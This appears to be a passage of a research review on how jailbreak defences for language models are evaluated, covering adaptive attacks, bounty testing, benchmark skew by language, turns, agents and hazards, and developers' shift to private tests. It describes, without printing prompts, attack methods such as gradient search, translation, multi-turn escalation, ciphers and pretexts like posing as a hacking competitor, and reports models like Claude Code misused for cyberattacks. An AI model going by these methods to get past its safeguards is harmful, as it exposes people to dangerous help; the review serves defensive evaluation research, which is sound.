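A defence may even depend on a quirk of one attack. A perplexity filter blocks text that a language model finds improbable, such as the strings of odd characters that GCG produces. *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* (2026) found that this filter was the strongest defence against GCG but failed completely against PAIR, which writes ordinary sentences. SmoothLLM, which makes small random changes to a prompt's characters, has a similar weakness. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*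 (2025) reports that in tests on Vicuna, GCG got past SmoothLLM 4% of the time and PAIR did so 55% of the time. The standard list of attacks was useful here because it includes both GCG and PAIR.

In *Beyond Surface-Level Patterns*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested seven existing defences on known hand-written jailbreaks and on variants they produced with eight attack methods. Six of the seven did worse on the variants. The defence that did best on the originals, a set of defensive instructions, let through 9.93% of them but 60.51% of the variants. The team's own defence let through just under 6% of each. Some of the variants may have been stronger attacks, so overfitting need not explain the whole increase. The team also chose the variants and designed the comparison in which its own defence did best.

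*DoubtProbe* (2026) describes coverage as the core limitation of safeguards fitted to known attacks, because new jailbreaks keep appearing and nobody can list them all in advance.

### Ten defence papers from 2025 and 2026

The table below lists ten papers that propose a defence. Four, including *TERM* (2026), came from a general search for jailbreak defences. The other six came from a search that named GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR and TAP. Besides papers already mentioned, these include *LightDefense* (2025), *Reasoned Safety Alignment* (2025) and *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* (2026).

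In an adaptive test, the attacker responds to the particular defence. A paper marked "not confirmed" may still include such a test.

| Defence paper | Year | Search | Attacks | Adaptive test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Candogan and colleagues | 2025 | General | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, PAP | Not confirmed |
| Xiang and colleagues | 2025 | General | Hand-written prompts, and variants from eight methods | Not confirmed |
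| *LightDefense* | 2025 | By attack name | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, SAP30, DeepInception | Not confirmed |
| *Reasoned Safety Alignment* | 2025 | By attack name | GCG, PAIR, TAP, PAP, DeepInception, GPTFuzzer, ReNeLLM | Partly |
| *Online Learning Defense against Iterative Jailbreak Attacks via Prompt Optimization* | 2025 | By attack name | I-GCG (a GCG variant), AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, LLMStinger | Not confirmed |
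| *KG-DF* | 2025 | By attack name | PAIR, TAP and one other | Not confirmed |
| *Re-Triggering Safeguards within LLMs for Jailbreak Detection* | 2026 | By attack name | GCG, PAIR, random search, I-FSJ, AutoDAN-Turbo | Yes |
| *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* | 2026 | By attack name | GCG, PAIR, AutoDAN-Turbo | Yes |
| *Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* | 2026 | General | GCG, AutoDAN, PAIR, TAP, PAP and five others | Not confirmed |
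| *TERM* | 2026 | General | GCG, AutoDAN, Cipher and four others | Not confirmed |

Only the four papers from the general search are evidence of how common the familiar attacks are. Three of them used GCG and AutoDAN. Four papers are far too few to estimate a rate, but the result fits the large number of mentions that Iyer and colleagues counted.

The lists of attacks do change, though. Both papers with a confirmed adaptive test also include a test against AutoDAN-Turbo, a later attack that builds its own library of strategies.

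Ordinary and adaptive tests can use the same attack. In its ordinary test, *Guaranteed Jailbreaking Defense via Disrupt-and-Rectify Smoothing* ran each attack on an unprotected model and then replayed the resulting prompts against the defence. In its adaptive test, it ran the attacks directly on the protected model, so an attack like PAIR could use the defence's responses to refine its prompts. A statement that a defence was tested against PAIR could therefore refer to either of two quite different tests.

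*Reasoned Safety Alignment* made a smaller adjustment. Its model writes a safety check before the final answer, so the team had GCG target the text after the check. They used only 50 requests because GCG is slow. *TERM* tested every defence on the same fixed attack prompts, which makes the comparison even but can't show how an attacker would respond to each defence.

### Small pixel changes as an earlier standard

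Research on image classifiers had already settled on a convenient threat model in the 2010s. Researchers had found that tiny changes to a picture could make a classifier mislabel it, even when a person saw no difference. The usual rule limited the size of the change. If *x* is the original picture, *y* its correct label and *δ* the change to its pixel values, the attacker looks for a *δ* such that

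*f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *y*, with ‖*δ*‖ₚ = (Σ |*δ*ᵢ|^*p*)^(1/*p*) ≤ *ε*

Here *f* is the classifier, *ε* is the largest change allowed, and *p* determines how to combine the changes to individual pixels into one measure. When *p* is 2, the formula gives ordinary straight-line distance. As *p* goes to infinity, it gives the largest change to any single value. A common limit on that largest change was 8/255, which lets each colour value move by at most 8 on the usual scale of 0 to 255.

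This rule made attacks easy to measure. If *ε* is small enough, the picture still shows the same thing, so nobody has to judge whether an attack has succeeded. The rule also suited automated search. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) recounts that simple algorithms that needed little computation broke image defences far more reliably than any human could.

But the rule doesn't match human perception or what real attackers can do. Shifting a picture of one-pixel-wide black and white stripes sideways by one pixel changes every value by the full 255 steps, though a person would hardly notice. Justin Gilmer and colleagues objected in 2018 that real attackers are rarely limited to changes nobody can see. For example, someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign. Gilmer and colleagues wanted researchers to start from what a plausible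 attacker wants and can do.

The usual argument for the rule was that a simple problem is worth solving first. A classifier that fails when pixels barely change is unlikely to withstand an attacker with more freedom, and an exact definition of the problem lets researchers tell whether a defence works. This is a good reason to study small changes, but not to call a classifier secure once it resists them.

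Even the simple problem of defending image classifiers proved hard. According to Nasr and colleagues, variants of known attacks regularly broke defences published at top conferences. Training a classifier on a fixed set of altered images also failed. The only training that gave meaningful robustness kept searching for new harmful changes, and it protected only against the kinds of change it searched for.

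Jailbreak research took the habit of automated testing from research on image attacks, but without an exact definition of the permitted attacks. For images, a formula covers every permitted change, and algorithms can search those changes well with little compute. An attacker can send a chatbot any text, and no algorithm searches that space reliably, so researchers use a handful of named attacks to represent all the others. Nasr and colleagues consider adaptive testing of language model defences worse than the testing of image defences was a decade earlier.

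### Attackers who respond to the defence

Nasr and colleagues re-tested 12 published defences with adaptive attacks. The attack success rates originally reported were near zero for most of the defences, but in the re-test they were above 90% for most of them.

Their attacks all repeat the same cycle of proposing an input, scoring the result and revising the most promising attempts. Of the three automated versions, one used a model's gradients, another trained a language model by trial and error to write attacks, and the third had a language model revise earlier attempts. In the fourth, more than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. For each defence, the team picked the methods it thought most likely to work.

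| Type of defence | Defences | Result under adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Added instructions | Spotlighting, Prompt Sandwiching, RPO | Above 95% for all three |
| Training on attacks | Circuit Breakers, StruQ, MetaSecAlign | 100% for Circuit Breakers, every tested case for StruQ, 96% for MetaSecAlign |
| Filters | Protect AI Detector, PromptGuard, PIGuard, Model Armor | 71% for PIGuard, above 90% for the others |
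| Hidden checks | Data Sentinel, MELON | Every tested case for Data Sentinel, 95% for MELON |

MetaSecAlign originally reported a 2% success rate for a fixed set of attacks. Nasr and colleagues ran the fixed attacks themselves against Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching and got success rates as low as 1%.

These results are strong evidence that a low score against fixed prompts does little to predict how a defence will perform against an attacker who can keep trying. The attacker didn't always need to know how the defence works, either. The automated search beat MELON 76% of the time without that knowledge and 95% of the time with it.

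Against RPO, the team's gradient attack followed GCG's original method and succeeded 96% of the time, so the study doesn't show that familiar attacks are weak. The result suggests that how testers run an attack can matter more than whether it is on the standard list. Replacing GCG with a newer set of fixed prompts would leave the same problem.

Of the twelve defences Nasr and colleagues tested, only RPO and Circuit Breakers, both from 2024, are mainly jailbreak defences. The other ten target prompt injection, so the study is weaker evidence about jailbreaks than readers might assume from its headline number. Nasr and colleagues used different benchmarks for different defences and warn against comparing the rates. They assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and did not try to measure how much harder each defence makes an attack. They accept that filters can still stop unsophisticated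 attackers.

On a selected subset of cases, people succeeded every time and the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. But a case counted as a human success if any one of hundreds of competitors broke it, so the comparison doesn't show that a typical person beats the search.

### Thirteen attacks against five defences

The 2026 systematization by Xu and colleagues, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy, used a broader list of attacks but no adaptive testing. The team ran 13 attacks on ten models, using 200 HarmBench requests, and tested five defences on two of the models. They chose one or two attacks from each category of their taxonomy. The selection includes PAIR but not GCG, TAP or the genetic AutoDAN.

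They measured each defence by its defence success rate:

DSR = (*α* − *α*_d) / *α*

where *α* is an attack's success rate without the defence and *α*_d is its rate with it. A defence that lowers an attack from 80% to 40% scores 50%, and so does one that lowers it from 10% to 5%. The averages below give all 13 attacks equal weight.

| Defence | What it does | Mistral 7B | Llama 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
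| Hidden State Guard | Examines the model's internal activity before it answers | 88% | 92% |
| CircuitBreaker | Retrains the model | 71% | 77% |
| Llama Guard | Screens prompts with a separate model | 69% | 58% |
| SelfReminder | Adds safety instructions | 31% | 91% |
| Aligner | Rewrites the model's answers | 45% | 39% |

Hidden State Guard cut the success rate of 11 of the 13 attacks by at least 96% on both models. The exceptions were MultiJail, which translates requests, and ActorBreaker, which works over several turns. On Mistral, the defence cut ActorBreaker's success rate by only 32%, so the attack still succeeded on about half of all requests. Without these two attacks, the average reduction would be more than 99% on both models. HarmBench and JailbreakBench initially included no translation or multi-turn attacks, so a defence like this could have looked almost perfect on the kinds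 of attack they did include.

How well a defence works also depends on the model. SelfReminder was nearly as good as Hidden State Guard on Llama but the worst of the five on Mistral. Xu and colleagues suggest that the effectiveness of added instructions depends on the safety training a model already has.

The team kept each attack's original settings and did not redesign attacks for each defence. CircuitBreaker's results in these tests look respectable, but Nasr and colleagues broke the same kind of defence on every HarmBench request they tried. The two studies used different attacks and perhaps different protected models, so the size of the gap between their results means little. Still, the gap is a good reason not to treat Hidden State Guard's scores as a measure of how it would perform against someone trying to evade it. Xu and colleagues themselves call for adaptive tests of defences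 that monitor a model's internal activity.

They also checked whether training on a benchmark could explain why some newer models did better, by retraining two older models, Qwen2.5 7B and Mistral 7B, on HarmBench. The average attack success rate fell by 27.9 percentage points on HarmBench and by almost as much, 26.1 points, on new requests chosen to have little overlap with it. The benefit varied greatly between attacks. On HarmBench, GPTFuzzer's average success rate on the two models fell from 81% to 3%, while ActorBreaker's fell only from 77% to 59%. The average attack success rate was still 32.1% for the retrained models, compared with 19.8% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so exposure to the benchmark probably explains only part of the newer models' advantage.

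### Paying people to break a defence

Anthropic instead let testers use any method they liked against a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) gave testers eight target questions and asked them to find a universal jailbreak that worked on all eight. The maximum bounty ranged from $25,000 to $35,000, depending on the round of testing.

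A language model graded the answers against lists of key information. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as well as one from a model without safeguards. Cunningham and colleagues called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five of the eight questions.

The defence changed in response to what testers found. An earlier version checked prompts and answers separately. Testers got past it by scattering a request through a longer text or having the model disguise its answer. Anthropic therefore built a classifier that checks the answer together with the prompt. The final system adds a first check that takes little compute and monitors the protected model's internal activity as the model writes. Exchanges it flags as suspicious go to a separate classifier, and the system combines the two scores.

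| Version | Test attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate checks on prompt and answer | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 |
| Joint check | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 |
| Two-stage joint check | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 |

Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours attacking the final system, and none found a jailbreak that worked on all eight questions. The system flagged only 0.05% of queries in a December 2025 trial on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, so it did not stop jailbreaks by refusing everything.

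The improvement between versions is less certain than it looks in the table. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 high-risk vulnerabilities, so finding one is unsurprising. If attempts were independent, testers would find one or none about 12% of the time even at the oldest version's rate. Anthropic also changed the bounties and replaced four of the eight questions between rounds.

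A failed search doesn't prove that no universal jailbreak exists. No bounty hunter found one for the two-stage version, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools. The result also covers only one group of hazards, and an attack that gets answers to two or three dangerous questions wouldn't count as high-risk.

Anthropic used fixed data during development, including about 7,000 exchanges from earlier human testing. When it compared ways of combining classifiers, it chose the weights that worked best on the test set. But people then attacked the finished system with whatever they could think of. They could also exploit weaknesses that no list of prompts would include. Cunningham and colleagues report, for example, that ordinary infrastructure bugs sometimes created effective jailbreaks.

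Few academic teams can afford this kind of test. Nasr and colleagues suggest that authors at least spend some time trying to break their own defence by hand, and release code that makes it easy for others to try. Neither step needs a large budget, but authors who want to publish a defence have a reason not to try too hard to break it.

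## Whether the tested attacks are a skewed sample

A defence that fits its test attacks too closely is mainly a problem if real attacks are different. Critics often call the standard attacks unrepresentative without saying what they should represent. They could be compared with the attacks people use, the attacks that could do the most harm, or the full range of available mechanisms, and a test can represent one of these well and another badly.

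### A measure of skew

Suppose mechanism *i* makes up a share *p*ᵢ of the attacks in a test and a share *q*ᵢ of the reference. Then

skew = ½ Σ |*p*ᵢ − *q*ᵢ|

The result is 0% if the shares are identical and 100% if the test and the reference have no mechanism in common. It is also the share of the test that somebody would have to replace to match the reference. (The half is there because each replacement removes one attack and adds another, so the sum counts it twice.)

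The numbers in this example are invented:

| | Role-play | Automated search | Translation | Skew of the test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test | 30% | 60% | 10% | – |
| Reference: how often people use it | 80% | 5% | 15% | 55% |
| Reference: potential harm | 25% | 60% | 15% | 5% |
| Reference: each available mechanism equally | 33% | 33% | 33% | 27% |

Measured against everyday use, the skew is ½ × (50 + 55 + 5) = 55%. This test is badly skewed for someone who cares about everyday use but nearly right for someone who cares about harm.

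The harm figures depend on a strong assumption, though. Automated search accounts for 5% of use and 60% of harm, while role-play accounts for 80% of use and 25% of harm, so the average automated attack must do about 38 times as much harm as the average role-play attack. That could be true if only capable people with dangerous aims use automated search, but nobody seems to have measured the ratio.

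The measured skew also depends on how finely one sorts the attacks. If the same test were sorted only into translated and untranslated attacks, the comparison would be between 10% and 15%, and the skew relative to use would drop from 55% to 5%. Surveys use different categories, so a single figure for all jailbreak tests would mean little. Looking at one dimension at a time is more useful.

### Language

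The best counts of what safety research covers are by language. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (Yong, Ermis and colleagues, 2025) reviewed nearly 300 safety publications from 2020 to 2024, dropped 28% as off topic, and sorted the rest by the languages they studied.

| Year | English only | Non-English or multilingual | English-only share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 6 | 1 | 86% |
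| 2021 | 8 | 3 | 73% |
| 2022 | 11 | 2 | 85% |
| 2023 | 26 | 8 | 76% |
| 2024 | 118 | 35 | 77% |

Over the five years, 169 of 218 papers (78%) covered only English. The gap widened from five papers in 2020 to 83 in 2024, mostly because the field grew. The English-only share has barely changed since 2023.

A count of datasets gives almost the same result. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) cites a survey in which 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English.

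These figures show that the tests are clearly skewed relative to the range of languages people speak. They don't show how skewed the tests are relative to real jailbreak attempts, because none of these sources records the languages used in those attempts. A test that was 78% English would overrepresent English by 28 percentage points if half of all attempts were in English, but would underrepresent it by 2 points if four fifths were.

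The review by Yong and colleagues covers safety research in general and includes only papers from Association for Computational Linguistics venues. Researchers there are probably more interested in languages other than English than security researchers are, so the English share of jailbreak papers may be even higher than in the review.

The neglected languages seem to matter. *LLM Safety Alignment in Low-Resource Languages* (Lemofouet, Uzor and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 50 studies selected from about 1,500 records and concluded that models remain less safe in languages with little training data. In a 2023 experiment, translating harmful requests into such languages succeeded against GPT-4 79% of the time, compared with under 15% for widely used languages. In another study, prompts that mixed languages got past GPT-4's safeguards about 40% of the time.

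Those models are old, and judges can misread translated attacks. The review included only work on multilingual or low-resource settings, and researchers who looked for a language gap and found none may have been less likely to publish. But the 50 studies use many different methods, so publication bias is unlikely to explain all of their results.

Translating the standard requests would not fully fix the problem either. Lemofouet and colleagues describe a case in which OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B gave users answers in Hausa that described toxic local products as safe for people. A test based on English requests is unlikely to include questions about those products.

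### Turns, agents and images

HarmBench and JailbreakBench started without multi-turn attacks, and Maple and colleagues put them outside the scope of the MLCommons test. But multi-turn benchmarks exist, and Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared theirs, *MultiBreak*, with four earlier ones. The largest of the four, RedQueen, has 56,000 conversations but only 656 distinct harmful goals, because it puts 1,400 requests into 40 templates. MHJ, which human testers wrote, has 406 goals in 537 conversations. MultiBreak has 2,665 goals in 10,389 conversations of two to six turns.

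Song and colleagues trained language models to write attack conversations, tested them on several target models, and kept the ones that succeeded reliably. Another model rewrote conversations that worked on only some targets. On a small DeepSeek model, the finished benchmark had success rates up to 54% higher than the next-best set. This result is partly a product of the method, because the team selected conversations that worked and used the same two language models as judges during construction and in the final test. Their more informative finding about skew is that some hazards look well defended in single-turn tests but much less so over several turns.

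MultiBreak reduces the skew towards single-turn attacks. However, it takes many of its harmful goals from existing sets, including AdvBench, HarmBench and JailbreakBench, so it repeats much of their choice of hazards.

Researchers can also turn multi-turn data back into a single-turn test. In *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, Helm, Liu and Yang (2026) took the final message from about a quarter of MultiBreak's conversations and sent each one to 82 models without the earlier messages. This makes such a large comparison much easier to run, but a gradual-escalation attack relies on the earlier messages to make the last one work.

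HarmBench, JailbreakBench and the two industry standards all test models as chatbots, not as agents, which carry out tasks with software tools instead of only answering questions. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) reports that, of 832 accounts Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, 80% had misused Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent.

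Guru and colleagues chose the 832 accounts because they had enough detail to classify, so they are not a random sample even of banned cyber accounts. A long session with a coding agent probably leaves more detail than a short chat. The data also record misuse rather than jailbreaks, and some of these people may have got help without defeating any safeguard. Even so, 80% is far from the roughly 0% in the standard tests.

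It is less clear that leaving out agents hides the most harmful cases. Anthropic's risk scores did not differ significantly between accounts that used only chat and those that used agents. However, the highest-scoring actor, a group whose espionage campaign Anthropic disrupted in 2025, stood out because it had Claude Code carry out many stages of its attacks autonomously. A test with one request and one reply can't reproduce such an attack.

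Attackers also use several models, as OpenAI reported in *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) and its February 2026 update. A benchmark that tests each model separately can't show what someone could do by giving each part of a job to whichever model will do it.

There is hardly anything to compare for image attacks. HarmBench includes three, but most surveys and the text tests in both industry standards leave images out. None of the misuse figures here gives the share of real jailbreaks that use an image.

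### Access to the model

GCG and AutoDAN, which need a model's parameters, account for about a tenth of all attack mentions in the papers Iyer and colleagues examined. No one knows how often such attacks are used outside research. *JailbreaksOverTime* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2025) leaves them out of its dataset of real jailbreaks, describing them as "less prevalent, costly to deploy" and requiring expertise. This is a sensible guess about attackers in 2023, the period the dataset covers, but the dataset can't confirm it because these attacks were excluded in advance.

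Misuse reports can't show whether the tested attacks are a skewed sample. Anthropic and Google see what people do with their hosted models, whose parameters are private, but they have no record of attacks that people run against open models on their own computers.

An attacker who has a model's parameters may not need GCG, because they can also retrain the model. Lemofouet and colleagues cite a study in which training safety-trained models on harmless data in a new language weakened their safeguards. GCG is more useful to an attacker who develops a prompt on an open model and then tries it on a closed one.

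Using such a prompt takes far less skill than finding it. Participants in the red-teaming challenge that Giarrusso and colleagues ran for *Guarding the Guardrails* lacked the time and computing power for automated search, but they could paste in strings that other people had found. They did so in 51 of 1,364 conversations.

Finding prompts is probably getting easier too. Jailbreak Foundry can turn an attack paper into working code in about half an hour. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) concludes that attackers no longer need advanced skills to carry out sophisticated cyberattacks. The same could soon be true of jailbreaks, which would weaken the argument that ordinary attackers won't use automated attacks.

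### Hazards and the wording of requests

Anthropic's September report covers seven areas: cyber operations, influence operations, surveillance, scams and fraud, biological misuse, conventional weapons, and distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers). OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) lists three entries on scams, four on covert influence operations, and one on "virtual targeting".

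The mismatch between HarmBench and Anthropic's seven areas partly reflects what threat intelligence teams look for. These teams look for spies and criminals, not people who want copyrighted text, so the seven areas don't include copyright. It accounts for 100 of HarmBench's 510 requests, which alone would be a skew of about 20% if the mismatch were taken literally. The teams also include distillation, which mainly harms the developer and which a set of harmful requests would hardly cover.

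Each company's reports are also biased in their own way. Anthropic says that its September cases "aren't typical misuse" but the most notable and novel activity it found. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) draws partly on incident response by Mandiant, Google's security firm, and that work favours cases where someone broke into a network. According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company finds cases through detection tools, its enforcement team, partners and public sources. The reports leave out any misuse that all of these miss, and a disguise that fools a model may also fool a detection tool.

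The number of cases in each area therefore doesn't measure its share of misuse, but the reports do suggest that misuse is unlikely to be spread evenly across hazards. Giving every category the same number of requests, as JailbreakBench does with ten and MLCommons with 24, is a good way to cover every hazard but a poor estimate of what people ask for.

The wording of the requests may also be unrealistic. Golchin and Wetter (2026), in *Intent Laundering*, searched AdvBench and HarmBench for common phrases and found a lot of openly incriminating language, such as "without getting caught". They argue that even fairly unskilled attackers rarely write this way. They also found that over 45% of AdvBench's requests were nearly identical to another request in the set. At a looser similarity threshold, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems.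 HarmBench had far fewer duplicates, with 16% at that looser threshold.

When Golchin and Wetter rewrote AdvBench's requests without the incriminating language, the average success rate across ten models rose from 3.86% to 87.54%. The rewriting amounts to a jailbreak, so the higher rate doesn't measure how often plain requests would succeed if they were worded more naturally. Their dataset analysis compared the requests with maths problems, not with real attacks. They work for Labelbox, which sells AI training data, so they have some interest in finding public datasets inadequate. But Mazeika and colleagues had already found heavy duplication in AdvBench.

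In one case Google describes, an attacker asked Gemini to find weaknesses in a compromised system, and Gemini refused. The attacker then claimed to be taking part in a hacking competition, got help, and kept using that story for several weeks. So some real attackers do disguise their requests, though this one started with a plain question.

### What people use when they choose for themselves

The oldest evidence about real jailbreaks comes from prompts that people shared online. Piet and colleagues assembled 3,900 jailbreaks from February to December 2023. Some came from JailbreakHub, the collection behind *Do Anything Now* (2023), whose labels the team corrected by hand. Others came from archived copies of a website where visitors voted on prompts, and the team sampled each prompt in proportion to its net votes. The dataset therefore favours prompts that visitors liked, which may not be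 those that people with harmful aims used. It also excludes multi-turn attacks and prompts written for a single harmful request.

The team trained a detector on the first month's data. It missed 0.2% of jailbreaks at first and 5.5% nine months later, as new prompts appeared. The mix of attacks had evidently changed, so even a sample that initially matched real use would gradually become skewed.

*WildTeaming at Scale* instead extracted tactics from conversations between users and chatbots, partly by hand and partly with GPT-4. *Adaptive Instruction Composition for Automated LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) reports that the resulting collection contains over 13,000 tactics. The collection reflects the tactics people use much more closely than a voting site does, though GPT-4 may have missed unfamiliar ones.

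Giarrusso and colleagues' challenge shows which attack techniques people choose when they have a goal and a time limit. Forty-eight master's students each had two hours to attack Minerva-7B, a small model trained on Italian and English. The team then labelled every technique in each conversation. Most conversations combined several, so the percentages of conversations using each technique add up to more than 100%.

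| Technique | Share of conversations | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Role-play and fiction | 51.0% | 15.1% |
| Conflicting goals | 45.7% | 11.9% |
| Overloading or distracting the model | 21.2% | 13.1% |
| Persuasion | 18.3% | 14.4% |
| Misleading context, including gradual escalation | 14.5% | 17.2% |
| Encoding and obfuscation | 10.2% | 9.4% |
| Plain request | 8.1% | 6.4% |
| Claiming special privileges | 7.3% | 11.0% |
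| Ready-made automated strings | 3.7% | 23.5% |

Seven of HarmBench's 15 text methods (47%) search for a string token by token, while only 3.7% of the students' conversations relied mainly on such strings. If we sort attacks only by whether they use automated strings, the skew is about 43 percentage points. But the rules of the challenge produced much of this difference, because the students couldn't run a search themselves.

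The students' choices are also only a rough guide to jailbreaks elsewhere. They mostly wrote in Italian, and some of their tasks, such as getting the model to reveal a secret word, had nothing to do with harmful content. They were presumably familiar with famous prompts like DAN, which succeeded in 7 of 22 attempts. *Don't Listen To Me* (2024) studied a more varied group of 92 people, but in the early days of jailbreaking.

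Experts choose different attacks from the students. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested 28 jailbreaks on Claude models. Most came from experienced red-teamers who had attacked deployed safeguards, and 19 of the 28 (68%) used ciphers. The students used encoding and obfuscation in only a tenth of their conversations, with little success.

The target model probably explains part of this contrast, because a complicated cipher only works if the model can read it. Zhu and colleagues found that Claude Opus 4.5 could decode ciphers that the smaller Haiku 4.5 could not. Averaged over all the jailbreaks, Haiku 4.5 lost 33.1% of its performance on science questions, while Opus 4.6 with maximum reasoning lost 7.7%. Encoding has become more useful to attackers since the early benchmarks, which didn't include it. But Anthropic's researchers picked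 the 28 jailbreaks, many of which were made to get past bioweapon safeguards, so 68% is not an estimate of how often experts use ciphers in general.

The misuse reports suggest another pattern, in which attackers invent a harmless reason for their requests. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in November 2025 that attackers were posing as students in hacking competitions or as security researchers. This resembles what Giarrusso and colleagues call benign context framing, the only technique that succeeded at least once on all nine tasks in their challenge. Benchmark designers can easily overlook such an attack because it needs no code and no special name.

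### When a skewed sample is good enough

There is a good argument that a skewed sample doesn't matter. Security tests are supposed to find the worst case, and a model that withstands only the average attack is not safe. If the tested attacks could get answers to every request that the untested ones could, then stopping the tested attacks would stop them all, and each type's share of the sample would be irrelevant.

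The standard attacks don't meet that condition. In tests by Xu, Hu and colleagues, Hidden State Guard stopped nearly every attack except a translation attack and a multi-turn attack. Filters for improbable text stop GCG but let PAIR through. A worst-case test therefore has to include the mechanisms that the defence being tested handles badly, and a list that omits whole mechanisms can easily miss them.

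A weaker version of the argument is that attacks are popular because they are strong, so a sample of popular attacks leans in the right direction. GCG's results in HarmBench support this. The student challenge offers a small test of the same idea, although it concerns what attackers choose and not what researchers choose. Across the seven families of hand-written techniques, the rank correlation between use and success is about 0.46, which is positive but could easily be chance with seven data points. Adding the automated strings brings it down to about zero, because they were the least used and the most successful. (That success rate rests on 12 successes in 51 conversations, so the true rate could be anywhere from about 14% to 37%.)

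Zhu and colleagues' results are harder to reconcile with the idea. The strongest attack in their study, an automated search from 2026, got past Anthropic's filters on 92% to 100% of queries. No other attack they tried, including GCG, combined such high evasion with so little loss of capability on all three protected models. The comparison favours the newer attack, because the team optimised it against those filters but used GCG as a fixed template. It is also too early to say whether benchmarks will adopt the newer attack. But the popular attacks evidently don't reliably represent the strongest ones.

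Skew also does little damage to an average if all mechanisms succeed about equally often. For any test and reference,

|ASR(test) − ASR(reference)| ≤ skew × (highest ASR − lowest ASR)

where the highest and lowest ASR are those of the individual mechanisms. In MLCommons' version 1.0, the reported rates of unsafe responses ran from 12.0% for the weakest category to 35.7% for role-play and templates. With a range of 23.7 points, a skew of 55% could shift the average by up to 13 points. That is more than the whole resilience gap of 7.57 points.

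There is better evidence that a skewed mix of hazards is fairly harmless, at least when comparing models. Helm and colleagues measured how similarly models responded to a set of requests, then predicted the attack success rate against each model from the rates for the five models most like it. Requests from any one hazard category helped predict success rates in all the others. Even harmless requests worked about as well as a typical harmful category. Models apparently differ more in their general willingness to comply than in which hazards they refuse, so a test with the wrong mix of hazards may still rank them roughly correctly.

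This result comes from single messages, and it doesn't show that the success rates themselves would be accurate. MLCommons found much larger increases under attack for some hazards than for others. A developer who needs to know how well a model resists requests about biological weapons still has to test those requests.

The table lists how strong the evidence is that standard tests are skewed in each dimension. "Shown" means counts exist for both the tests and the reference, or the imbalance is too large to doubt.

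| Dimension | Evidence of skew | Reference | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | Shown | Languages people speak | Languages of real jailbreak attempts |
| Chat or agent | Shown for cyber misuse | Accounts that Anthropic banned | Similar counts for other hazards and developers |
| Single or multi-turn | Likely | Real use | Share of real jailbreaks that take several turns |
| Images | Unknown | Real use | Any count of real attacks that use images |
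| Access | Likely | Real use | Attacks that people run privately on open models |
| Hazards | Likely | Recorded misuse | Misuse that developers don't detect or look for |

Nobody knows, for any dimension, whether the tested attacks are skewed relative to potential harm, because nobody has estimated how much harm an average attack of each kind does. The gaps in the data on real use would be easier to fill. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google could publish how the jailbreak attempts they detect break down by mechanism, language and setting, and explain how they detected them.

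## What a safety claim based on standard attacks can support

Developers usually make claims about jailbreaks in system cards, the documents they publish with a new model to describe its abilities, tests and safeguards. Nobody knows how closely the standard attacks match the ones people use, so a claim's value depends on which attacks the developer ran and what it concluded from them. OpenAI's releases since 2025 show how the evidence has changed and how much it can support.

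### OpenAI's move to private tests

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported results on StrongREJECT, a benchmark anyone can run. According to SC Media, GPT-5 did about as well as two older OpenAI models, o3 and GPT-4o, and people inside and outside the company had spent about 5,000 hours attacking it. At least three groups of researchers still said they had jailbroken it.

OpenAI reported StrongREJECT scores again for GPT-5.2. But Promptfoo's *GPT-5.2 Initial Trust and Safety Assessment* reports that a jailbreak got the model to write scripts an adult could use to manipulate children.

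By September 2026 the evidence was quite different. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) names neither StrongREJECT nor any published attack, such as GCG or PAIR, in its jailbreak sections. The table lists the main evidence for four models. A GPU-hour is one hour of work by one AI chip.

| Model | Evidence about jailbreaks | Can outsiders repeat the test? |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | StrongREJECT, about 5,000 hours of red-teaming | StrongREJECT only |
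| GPT-5.5 (April 2026) | $25,000 bounty for a prompt that unlocks five biology questions | By application |
| GPT-5.6 (2026) | Over 700,000 GPU-hours of automated search, outside testers | No |
| GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) | Private prompts, adaptive attackers, automated search, four outside firms | No |

The bounty's terms come from Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026), and the GPU-hours from OpenAI's card for the GPT-5.6 preview.

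The change probably happened partly because old tests had become too easy. OpenAI retired two of its prompt injection tests because recent models scored too close to the maximum for the tests to tell them apart. Other developers have also used both kinds of evidence. Google's Gemini 1.5 team took materials from JailbreakBench in 2024, and Anthropic paid outsiders to attack its classifiers.

When a safety claim is based on private tests, the attacks it covers depend less on which ones are well known. Like MLCommons' secret list, private tests also make the claim harder to check.

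### What one robustness claim rests on

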